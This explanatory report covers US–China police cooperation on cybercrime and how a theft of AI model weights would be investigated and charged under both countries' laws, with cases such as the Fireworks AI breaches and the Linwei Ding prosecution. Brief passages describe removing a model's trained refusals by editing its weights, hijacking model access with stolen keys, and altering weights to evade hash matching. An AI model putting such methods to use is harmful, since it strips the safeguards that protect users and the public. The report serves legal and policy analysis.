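# US–China police cooperation on cybercrime and the criminal theft of AI model weights

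## What the theft of model weights is and how two police forces work together

US–China police cooperation on cybercrime is the exchange of leads, evidence and suspects between American and Chinese law enforcement agencies in cases of hacking, online fraud and other computer crime. It goes back at least to 2006, when the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, and China's minister of public security, Zhou Yongkang, signed five memorandums of understanding that covered cybercrime among other topics. The two governments have since suspended and revived this cooperation as relations worsened or improved. Their police forces do not appear to have worked together on a case in which criminals stole the weights of an advanced AI model, the file of numbers that makes it work. Most of the evidence on how they would handle one comes from their record on other crimes.

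In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates hacking and the theft of trade secrets. It is part of the Department of Justice, which prosecutes the cases and exchanges formal requests for evidence with other countries. The FBI's counterpart is the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's national police ministry. *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026) counts at least 205 agreements that the MPS signed with 74 countries between 2006 and 2025. The separate Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service, and the United States accuses it of directing many of the hackers who break into American companies. The FBI also does counterintelligence, so it asks the MPS for help with fraud cases while trying to catch the MSS's agents.

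### Weights, and what counts as stealing them

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Developers train the model on huge quantities of text and other data, gradually adjusting the weights until the output is good. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes the weights as billions of parameters that represent what the model knows. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) closed, so customers send questions to the company's servers and get answers back without receiving the weights. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights for anyone to download.

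A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model outside the company's control. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on a model that people run for themselves are "effectively meaningless" because they can bypass them. They can also edit the weights to remove the model's trained refusals, which practitioners call abliteration. Cappos was talking about models that their developers had published, but abliteration works the same way on stolen weights.

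Nobody can recall a copied file. The owner still has the original, but the copy doesn't signal its location, and police who seize a server holding stolen weights can't rule out a second copy elsewhere. In a bank fraud, investigators can sometimes freeze the money days later and return it. After a weight theft, they can only arrest people, seize the proceeds and take down the copies they know of, so the hours before the file spreads matter more than anything that happens in court.

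Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission, by hacking or through an insider. News reports also use "stealing AI" for several other things, including distillation. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, defines distillation as training a "student" model to reproduce the behavior of a "teacher". The student learns from the teacher's answers, and the teacher's weights never leave the owner's servers. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reported that American law enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of copying US labs' intellectual property in this way. The two governments disagree about distillation, so a police request about a hacked server would have a better chance if it didn't mention it.

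Criminals also steal access to models without taking the weights. In what security researchers call LLMjacking, they use someone else's model through a stolen key or an unprotected server, and the owner pays for the computing. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests, and one group of operators sent it their entire set of instructions for an automated hacking agent. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, says Google's threat researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on underground markets at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the lab blocked the account, but a lab would have no account to block if someone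 were running stolen weights.

Some leaks involve models that the developer was already distributing. Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023 to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta let almost anyone download the next version that July. In January 2024 an older model by the French company Mistral AI appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak led to a publicly known prosecution, and police in two countries seem unlikely to spend effort on a file that its owner had already given to so many outsiders.

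### Who steals weights, and who would want them

The thief may be a state service, a criminal group or an insider with legitimate access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, grades attackers by capability, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations, and puts cybercrime syndicates and insiders together in the middle. The buyer may be a criminal, who wants a model that won't refuse to write malware or scam messages; a company, which wants a rival's work without the cost of training; or a state, which wants the capability for its military or its spies. Instead of selling the weights, a thief can also demand a ransom from the developer.

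How much money criminals could make from stolen weights is uncertain. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post Banerjee calls hastily written, Banerjee argues that selling public access to a stolen model would not be profitable. Even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices, Banerjee reasons, though a model that was not previously on sale and is unusually good for its cost might be an exception. But according to the LB.ua summary, some criminal groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there, at the victim's expense. This weakens the argument against a small private service, but less so for a frontier model, which needs so much hardware that the owner of the hijacked machines would probably notice. A gang with frontier weights would more likely sell the file outright or extort the developer than sell access to the model. Police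 would then be looking for one sale, perhaps on a closed forum, instead of a visible service.

Police cooperation suits cases in which neither the thief nor the buyer acts for a government. If hackers working for the MSS stole the weights, the United States would be asking the MPS to investigate another part of the Chinese state, and American authorities treat such thefts as espionage anyway. Cooperation is similarly difficult when a gang steals the weights and a government buys them, because that government has a strong reason to let the inquiry lapse. The easiest case for both sides is a gang that sells weights to fraudsters, since it endangers people in both countries and has no government backing.

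Company buyers fall in between. A firm that buys stolen trade secrets is legally an ordinary suspect, but if it is a Chinese AI developer, the MPS would have to search a company in an industry that Beijing wants to succeed, at the request of a rival government. Insiders usually live and work near the victim, where the FBI can arrest them without foreign help, so China's cooperation matters only if the suspect has fled there, or if the buyer or the stolen copy is there.

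Investigators rarely know on the first day which of these cases they have, because spies and thieves use the same methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that a Chinese cyberespionage group took part in one of the server hijackings that LB.ua describes. The same hackers may work both for the state and for themselves. When the Justice Department charged twelve Chinese nationals in March 2025, it alleged that contract hackers had broken into computers at the direction of the MSS and the MPS and also on their own initiative. Two of the twelve were MPS officers. An American request about stolen weights would therefore go to a ministry that American prosecutors have accused of hacking. An FBI agent deciding whether to send the request has to guess who is behind the theft, and if the agent wrongly rules out the state, the request warns the thief.

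### The cases on record

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of criminals stealing the weights of a frontier model. Such a theft could still have happened without becoming public, because a company whose weights were stolen might not know, and would have strong reasons to keep quiet if it did.

The closest case is Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, that hosts and runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It was breached twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that Fireworks discovered the first breach on October 6, and that investigators traced it to a well-known criminal group that hacks for money. The group took account and billing information, along with "secrets", the keys that give people and programs access to other systems. In the second breach,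 intruders got into an outside cloud provider on October 23, used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines, and ran their own program there. They took invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) dates the notice to customers to November 9.

UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, reports that the intruders in the earlier breach reached "partially created" models in some cases. Inc. Russia, citing a Fireworks statement, lists model weights among the data exposed in the later one. Neither article identifies whose weights they were. Fireworks gives developers access to open models, which anyone can download, so the most likely loss is versions that customers had adapted with their own data.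 Such a version could be valuable to its owner and still be far less capable than the leading models.

It is also unclear whether the thieves were after weights. Fireworks believes that they acted for money and may have wanted to resell access to models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which relays TechCrunch. The damage came through Fireworks' customers. Uber began notifying almost 150,000 drivers about stolen personal data, and at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, an intruder used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Fireworks notified law enforcement. UNN reported in November that the people behind the later attack had not been identified, and none of these accounts links either breach to China. The case is still a useful example for police of how criminals might obtain weights from a supplier, mixed in with billing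 records and perhaps without having planned it.

The insider cases on record involve AI secrets other than model weights. The US Department of Justice announced the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom it had charged with seven counts of economic espionage (stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government) and seven of theft of trade secrets, all concerning the hardware and software on which Google trains and runs its models. The espionage part of the verdict no longer seems to stand. *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison for the theft of AI trade secrets, while Ding asked for home confinement and pointed to his acquittal on economic espionage. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors accuse a former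 product engineer of hiding a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television to capture executives' confidential conversations. American police arrested both men in the United States.

AI developers are acting as though they expect someone to try to steal their model weights. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model to strengthen its protection against weight theft. The delay lasted more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In the same period, a team of friendly hackers got into the company's internal Slack messages through flaws in other firms' software. In *AI #192*, the newsletter writer thezvi called it the scariest hack of the season and attributed much of the lack of serious damage so far to who had been doing the hacking.

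### What police can ask of each other

If a gang stole a frontier model's weights and the trail led to a server in China, the FBI's most urgent request would be to preserve the data there. Companies that rent out servers delete their logs on a schedule, and customers can wipe a machine in minutes. A preservation request asks the other side's police to make the company keep a snapshot of login records, payment details and the contents of the disk. The receiving state gives up little by agreeing, because nobody abroad sees the data yet. Under US law, a provider must keep existing records for 90 days when a government agency asks, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. The FBI can use that power for a foreign colleague. Weight theft leaves good traces if somebody saves them in time, because open models near the frontier fill hundreds of gigabytes and a transfer of that size shows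 up in network records.

Police can also share leads, such as an internet address, the name behind an account, a cryptocurrency wallet or a screenshot of an offer for sale. This is police-to-police cooperation, which can be as quick as an email and needs no judge or treaty. The officer who receives a lead uses it to decide where to look, but would normally need more formal evidence to prove it in court. The drawback in this kind of case is that to ask the MPS about a server, the FBI must tell an agency of the Chinese state that a frontier model's weights have been stolen and roughly where they are.

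Evidence for a trial takes longer to obtain. A court needs to know who copied the disk, when, and whether anyone could have altered it since, so the evidence has to come through official channels with documentation. Governments request and send such evidence through mutual legal assistance, which the United States and China provide under an agreement signed in 2000. The requested state can refuse, and it may take months to answer.

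The largest request one police force can make of another is to hand over a suspect. Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect under a treaty, and the United States and China have no such treaty. They can still use repatriation, in which one country deports a wanted person or hands him over, usually as a political decision and sometimes in the hope of getting someone in return. Zhuang and colleagues found that 69 of the 170 bilateral MPS agreements they studied cover transnational crime, and that such agreements often provide for these handovers, information sharing and joint evidence collection.

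A police force can save a log or pass a tip to a foreign force largely at its own discretion. Before handing over court evidence, and especially a person, a state will usually check whether the act would also be a crime under its own law, a condition called dual criminality.

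## Checking that the theft is a crime in both countries

Dual criminality depends on the act, whatever each country calls the offence. In *Collins v. Loisel*, a 1922 extradition case, the US Supreme Court held that the particular act need only be criminal in both countries, even if one country's offence is broader than the other's. An official who receives a foreign request supposes that the facts it describes happened at home and looks for any domestic offence that covers them. If there is none, the 2000 Agreement lets either government refuse to gather evidence.

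Chinese police generally have to open a criminal case before they can search premises or detain anyone, and for most of the offences that fit weight theft, they need to show a minimum loss to the victim or profit to the thief. An FBI agent who wants a search or detention therefore has to describe the theft as an offence under Chinese law, preferably with a figure for the loss or profit.

### The American offences

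Hacking into an AI lab to steal model weights is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and obtains information. The maximum sentence is normally one year in prison. It rises to five if the hacker acted for financial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000, and frontier weights are worth far more than that. Demanding a ransom for the stolen file is a separate offence under the same section.

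Section 1030 is a poor fit for insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he did so for a bad reason. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights is in much the same position, so prosecutors could use Section 1030 only if he had gone into parts of the system that were closed to him.

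US prosecutors would charge an insider with theft of trade secrets under Section 1832, which carries up to ten years in prison and applies equally to hackers. The U.S. Code defines a trade secret as almost any business, scientific or technical information, including programs and codes, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Closed weights seem to qualify easily, since the lab guards the file and rivals who had it would save the cost of training. The weakest part of the case is the lab's security, because a defence lawyer could argue that a lab that let hundreds of employees and suppliers reach the file had not taken reasonable measures. But courts don't require perfect security. They have accepted confidentiality agreements,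 limits on access and ordinary site security, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

Prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended an economic benefit for someone other than the owner, and that he intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The benefit doesn't need to materialise. An activist who posted a lab's weights online because he thought AI should be free could argue that he intended no economic benefit, although prosecutors would reply that he meant the people who downloaded the file to profit from it.

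Until 2012, Section 1832 had a gap that would have affected unreleased models. A federal appeals court threw out the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken the source code of Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system, because the bank used the system internally and never meant to sell it. Congress responded by extending the offence to secrets related to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce. Section 1832 now very probably covers the weights of a model that a lab has finished but not released.

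The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision, Section 1831, applies when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, an organisation that government substantially controls, or its agent. Prosecutors need not prove intent to harm the owner. Individuals face up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Companies face a fine of up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to them, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs they avoided. Section 1832 uses a similar formula for companies, with $5 million in place of $10 million. For a company that bought frontier weights instead of training its own model, the avoided cost could come to hundreds of millions of dollars.

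Section 1837 extends both trade-secret offences to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States. A hacker in Shenzhen who copies a file from a server in Oregon meets the second condition. If he sells the file to someone else in Shenzhen who had no part in the hack, it's much less clear that American prosecutors can charge the buyer. Chinese police would not have this problem, because the purchase took place in China.

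Wire fraud under Section 1343 carries the longest sentence of the ordinary charges, up to 20 years. It covers any scheme to obtain money or property by deception that uses interstate or international communications. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential information counts as property, so the offence could cover a hacker who tricked an employee into revealing a password. China's fraud offence fits less well because it usually involves a victim who is deceived into handing something over. This shouldn't matter for dual criminality, because the Chinese official can use the hacking or trade-secret offence for the same act.

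Export controls are the least useful of the American laws for a request to Beijing. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A new regulation later formally rescinded it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, dates that regulation to November 19, 2026. The new regulation mainly covers chips and remote access to them, and there no longer appears to be any general, published control aimed at weights.

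The department can still act through individual letters. On June 12, 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the step unprecedented. The department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable became available again on July 1, while Mythos stayed restricted to approved American institutions. It also reports that none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. A letter to Anthropic gives a thief little notice of what is forbidden, so a criminal case based on it would be hard to prove. China also objects to American technology controls and does not make it a crime to break them. The FBI would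 do better to leave the controls out of its request.

### The Linwei Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best available test of how American courts apply these laws to AI secrets. Ding, a Chinese national and US permanent resident, copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, moved between spring 2022 and spring 2023. During that period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors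 that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven for economic espionage. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. Most of the evidence of a government link came from later in 2023, when Ding applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. Prosecutors argued that the crime was still going on that December, when he downloaded the same files to his personal laptop, but Chhabria thought the theft was complete by April.

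Evidence of this kind can support a conviction if the timing is right. In *United States v. Zheng*, a US appeals court upheld a conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage over turbine designs. The defendant had started two businesses in China, asked local governments for funding, explained how the ventures fitted national policy, and sent his employer's secrets to a partner. A thief can copy a weights file in hours, which leaves even less time than in Ding's case for a government link to form during the theft. If a gang steals weights for money and finds a state buyer a month later, Section 1831 probably doesn't cover the original theft, though it could cover the sale.

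US prosecutors seeking China's help may do best to avoid an espionage charge, because for that charge they would have to name a foreign government, often China's, as the beneficiary. Section 1832 covers the same copying without that accusation.

Chhabria let the seven trade-secret counts stand, each of which carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient. The range for this kind of crime depends heavily on the money lost, so a range that low suggests that the court attributed little or no provable loss to the theft.

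Both sides are appealing, the government to restore the espionage counts and Ding to overturn the rest. On October 19, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). By then, an American jury had convicted Ding and the judge had upheld the theft counts. If a Chinese AI company is among the suspects, the United States should expect the same response, even if the two countries' offences match.

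### The Chinese offences

The closest Chinese counterpart to Section 1832 is Article 219 of the Criminal Law. It covers anyone who obtains a trade secret by theft, bribery, fraud, coercion, electronic intrusion or other improper means, and anyone who then discloses it, uses it or lets others use it. It also covers people who disclose or use a secret in breach of a duty of confidentiality, and those who knowingly obtain it from a thief. China's definition of a trade secret resembles the American one in requiring that the information be unknown to the public, have commercial value and be protected by its owner. The Supreme People's Court has listed algorithms, data and computer programs among the technical information that can qualify.

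Article 219 applies only if the circumstances are "serious". The sentence is up to three years in prison, or three to ten years if the circumstances are "especially serious". In April 2025, China's highest court and highest prosecution office jointly issued a judicial interpretation on intellectual-property crime that sets monetary thresholds for both. The case is serious if the owner lost, or the offender gained, at least 300,000 yuan (a little over $40,000). The threshold falls to 100,000 yuan if the offender was punished for trade-secret infringement in the previous two years. The case is especially serious at ten times the standard amount, or if the theft drove the owner out of business.

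The interpretation also treats obtaining a secret by exceeding one's authorised use of a computer system as electronic intrusion. It therefore covers an insider who copies weights even if he had a valid password, and the question on which Van Buren won his case doesn't arise.

Article 219-1, which China added in 2021, punishes stealing, buying or illegally supplying trade secrets for organisations or people outside China. The maximum sentence is five years, or 15 in serious cases, which is the normal limit for a fixed prison term. The basic offence has no minimum loss. Unlike Section 1831, it covers theft for any foreign customer, not only a foreign government. Its wording would cover a gang in China that stole weights from an American lab for a buyer in Russia. But China adopted it mainly to protect its own companies' secrets, and it is uncertain whether prosecutors would use it to protect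 an American company's.

Under Article 285, anyone who breaks into a computer system and takes data faces up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. A 2011 judicial interpretation sets low thresholds. A case is serious if the hacker gained 5,000 yuan (about $700) or caused 10,000 yuan of economic loss, which can include the cost of restoring data and systems. A lab that hired outside investigators would spend more than that on the first day, although it might have to show that the money was spent on restoration. Article 285 is a much easier basis than Article 219 for opening a case in China over a theft by hacking.

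Article 286 makes it a crime to delete, alter or add data, or to disrupt a system, if the consequences are serious. The maximum sentence is five years, or 15 if the consequences are especially serious. Copying weights alone changes nothing on the victim's machine, so it would not normally be an offence under this article. Thieves who also encrypted the lab's servers, or deleted its logs to hide the copying, could be covered by it.

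None of these articles requires the victim to be Chinese. Under Article 6 of the Criminal Law, China has jurisdiction if either the act or its result takes place on its territory, so a hacker in Chengdu who attacks a server in Oregon commits a crime in China. Chinese courts have applied these articles many times, though mostly in cases with Chinese victims.

### Matching the offences

Weight theft can involve several people who do different things, and what each of them did must be a crime in both countries. The table gives the highest prison terms that would realistically apply.

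| Act | United States | China | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking a lab and copying the weights | Unauthorised access (1030), 5 years; trade-secret theft (1832), 10; wire fraud (1343), 20 | Obtaining computer data (285), 7 years; trade-secret infringement (219), 10 | Showing who was at the keyboard |
| An insider copying the file | Trade-secret theft, 10 years; unauthorised access only if he entered a closed part of the system | Trade-secret infringement, 10 years; supplying secrets abroad (219-1), 15 | Reaching 300,000 yuan under Article 219 |
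| Buying the file and reselling it | Trade-secret theft, by receiving or selling, 10 years | Trade-secret infringement, 10 years; handling the proceeds of crime (312), 7 | Proving that the buyer knew |
| Running the stolen model | Trade-secret theft, by possessing or copying, 10 years | Trade-secret infringement, by use, 10 years | Tying the running model to the stolen file |

Article 312 is China's general offence of concealing or dealing in the proceeds of crime. The 2011 interpretation extends it to people who buy or resell data they know came from hacking, once their illegal income reaches 5,000 yuan. Chinese police can therefore pursue a reseller without first settling whether the weights are a trade secret.

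All four acts are therefore crimes in both countries, at least as the laws are written. But Articles 219 and 285 set a maximum sentence of only three years when a case is "serious" but not "especially serious". That could matter under the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. So the FBI should document the full loss, not just enough to open a case.

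### Weights that have already leaked

Information stops being a trade secret once it is widely known, so who is guilty depends on when the weights leaked. The person who copied the weights while they were secret committed a crime, even if the weights were later published. It is less clear whether someone who downloads them a month after publication is stealing anything.

American courts have dealt with a similar case. In 2004 parts of the source code of Microsoft's Windows leaked onto the internet, and William Genovese, who ran a website for hackers, offered a copy for sale. He argued that the offence was too vague to apply to something he had found online. The court rejected this because illicitly released information can still be a secret if it has not become generally known, and Genovese's sales pitch showed that he knew the code was hard to get. A seller who advertises frontier weights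 as exclusive would also be admitting that they are hard to get.

Stolen weights eventually lose trade secret protection if they spread widely enough. Congress narrowed the definition of a trade secret in 2016. Information used to qualify if the general public didn't know it, but now it must also be unknown to others who could profit from it, such as rival developers. Chinese law has a similar test, based on what people in the relevant field generally know or can easily obtain. Weights that had been on a public file-sharing network for a week would probably fail both tests, while weights that a few buyers had obtained on a closed forum would probably still pass. This is another reason to hurry, since a request that is sound for the first buyers might fail for people who buy the weights a few days later.

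In the United States, prosecutors can sometimes avoid having to prove secrecy by charging an attempt. The Congressional Research Service notes that several courts have convicted people of attempting to steal trade secrets without proof that the material was secret, because the defendants believed it was. This would help the FBI if an undercover agent sold a worthless file to a suspect who believed it contained frontier weights. At least one appeals court has expressed doubts about extending the rule to information that is already public.

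### Putting a price on the loss

American prosecutors don't need to prove that the owner lost money, because the secret's potential value is enough for a conviction. The loss matters mainly for the sentence. It was still a problem at that stage in Ding's case, where the defence called the evidence for the government's proposed term speculative, as Atkins reported.

In China, the size of the loss decides whether there is a crime under Article 219, so how the court values the loss matters. If the thief has taken the secret by improper means but not yet used or disclosed it, the court can value the loss at a reasonable licence fee. If he has used it, the loss is the owner's lost profit or the licence fee, whichever is higher. If the theft has made the secret public, the court can count its whole commercial value, based on the cost of developing it and the income it would have earned.

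Under these rules, the theft of a frontier model should pass the 300,000 yuan threshold in every case, but proving it could be difficult. Labs rarely license their weights, and the nearest comparison is their confidential contracts with the cloud companies that host their models. The lab would have to show contracts or training budgets to Chinese police, and might hesitate to give that information to a rival country's government. The licence fee is still a better measure than lost profit, especially when the theft is discovered early and the lab may not have lost any customers yet.

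Chinese investigators also commonly ask experts to confirm that the information was not public and that the suspect's copy matches the owner's. To check the match, the lab could send them a hash of the weights instead of the weights themselves. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and if it matches the hash of the file on the seized server, the two files are practically certain to be identical. But thieves can defeat this check by slightly altering the weights, for example to remove the model's refusals, and the experts would then need a more elaborate comparison.

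### What a buyer must know

Both countries require proof that a buyer knew the weights were stolen. American courts disagree about how much more he must know. The Justice Department and some courts say he need only know that the information belonged to someone else who had an exclusive right to it. Other courts require proof that he knew it had the general features of a trade secret. The difference is small for frontier weights, since anyone trying to buy them knows that the labs keep them closed.

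China used to be able to convict a buyer who "should have known" that a trade secret was stolen, but since the 2021 amendment to Article 219, prosecutors must prove actual knowledge. Judges can still infer it from circumstances such as an absurdly low price, payment in cryptocurrency or an anonymous seller. An individual who bought a file advertised as a leaked Claude model would have little defence. Knowledge would be harder to prove against a company that hired a consultant and received a remarkably good model from him, because the managers could say that they thought he had trained it.

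Customers of a service that runs on stolen weights send questions and receive answers without ever possessing the file. Even if they suspect where the model came from, neither Section 1832 nor Article 219 clearly covers them, so police would normally treat them as witnesses. The company that rents out the servers is usually in the same position until someone tells it what is on them. A police warning therefore has a legal as well as a practical effect, because a host that keeps the file online afterwards can no longer claim it didn't know what it was hosting.

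### Distillation

Distillation is much harder to fit into these offences, because the distiller only collects answers that the lab's own service sent out. American law still protects a secret when customers use the product, but they may lawfully try to work out how the product works, because the U.S. Code expressly excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. That definition was written for civil lawsuits, but it would also help a defendant in a criminal case.

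Prosecutors would focus on how the distiller got the answers. Misrepresentation counts as an improper means, and Section 1832 covers obtaining a secret by deception, so opening thousands of accounts under false names to get round a ban on Chinese users might support a charge of trade-secret theft or wire fraud. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a civil case about a database of insurance prices. Anyone could look up a single price, but the court held that using a bot to collect millions of them might still be improper. A criminal conviction would be much harder to win, because prosecutors would have to identify the secret and prove that the distiller knew he was taking it. Neither country appears to have convicted anyone for distillation.

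Chinese law also allows reverse engineering. Article 285 covers obtaining data by "other technical means", and Chinese courts have convicted people who got round technical blocks to scrape websites. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, prohibits companies from obtaining a competitor's data by fraud or by evading technical protections, but regulators and civil courts enforce it. A Chinese prosecutor could in theory use these laws and rulings to build a case against an aggressive distiller, but the defendant would be a Chinese AI company whose competitors may do the same thing.

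The legal position changes if the distiller uses stolen accounts, because taking other people's login details by hacking is a crime in both countries. Section 1030 covers it in the US and Article 285 in China, where 500 sets of ordinary login credentials are enough to make the case serious.

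## The cybercrime dialogue of 2015 to 2017: what it did and why it lapsed

Even if a theft is clearly a crime in both countries, the FBI needs someone in Beijing who will answer its request. Between 2015 and 2017 the two governments tried to guarantee a response through the US–China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues. It met three times under President Obama and once under President Trump, with a new name and a wider agenda.

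### The accord of September 2015

Official talks on cybersecurity had stopped in May 2014, when China suspended a joint working group after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime*. The Obama administration then moved towards sanctions. An order of April 2015 let it freeze the property of people behind serious hacking, and by late August newspapers were reporting that it might do this to Chinese companies. About a week before President Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

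Xi and Obama announced their accord on September 25, 2015. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the two governments promised timely answers to each other's requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity, including requests to investigate crimes and collect electronic evidence. They also pledged that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to give companies a competitive advantage.

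The pledge attracted most of the attention. Burke (2021) writes in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security. Two months after the pledge, the G20 adopted almost the same words. But Xi and Obama did not define the boundary between the two kinds of hacking, and both tacitly accepted that spying for national security would continue.

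If criminals stole model weights, the promise to answer requests would matter more than the pledge, which covers only theft that governments commit or knowingly support. The promise applies whoever the thief is. It also covers stopping malicious activity on a country's own territory, which could include taking down a server that holds stolen weights. But each country promised to cooperate only as far as its own laws allowed, and the accord set no deadline for an answer.

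The dialogue was meant to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests. It would meet twice a year, with the US attorney general and homeland security secretary on one side and a Chinese minister on the other. If the MPS did not answer an FBI request, the attorney general could raise it with the minister in charge, and officials could use a new hotline in the meantime. The day after the announcement, Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that Obama had also kept the threat of sanctions.

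### The three meetings

Attorney General Loretta Lynch, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson and Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, chaired the first meeting in Washington on December 1, 2015. The Chinese delegation included representatives of the MSS, the agency American officials most suspected of hacking. China's military did not take part, which the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank, blames on the 2014 charges.

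According to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon the other side should answer. The governments do not appear to have published the guidelines, so outsiders can't tell whether an answer was due in days or months. The ministers also planned a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented case to learn each side's role. They put off deciding the hotline's scope and procedures until the next meeting. Their list of crimes for joint casework included trade-secret theft, along with child exploitation, fraud and terrorist use of technology.

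Lynch and Johnson missed the second meeting, in Beijing on June 14, 2016, because of the mass shooting in Orlando. Suzanne Spaulding, an undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security, went instead. By then officials had held the tabletop exercise, and they planned another. They approved a work plan for the hotline, which they agreed to test before September. The two sides also promised to prioritize cooperation against cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial gain, according to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). Zhang's *China, US take aim at cybercrime* (2016) reported that the MPS announced the same priority in China.

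The other promises of June 2016 were more technical. The two sides would hold a workshop on handling formal requests for evidence, and regularly exchange samples of malicious software with analysis of how it worked. They also discussed the 24/7 High Tech Network, a list of contacts in different countries for urgent requests about electronic evidence, such as preserving a server overnight, but the joint summary records no decision about it. Daily communication between the two sides was still rudimentary. Spaulding told reporters that they were very pleased to have temporary email addresses for sharing information and were working on permanent ones.

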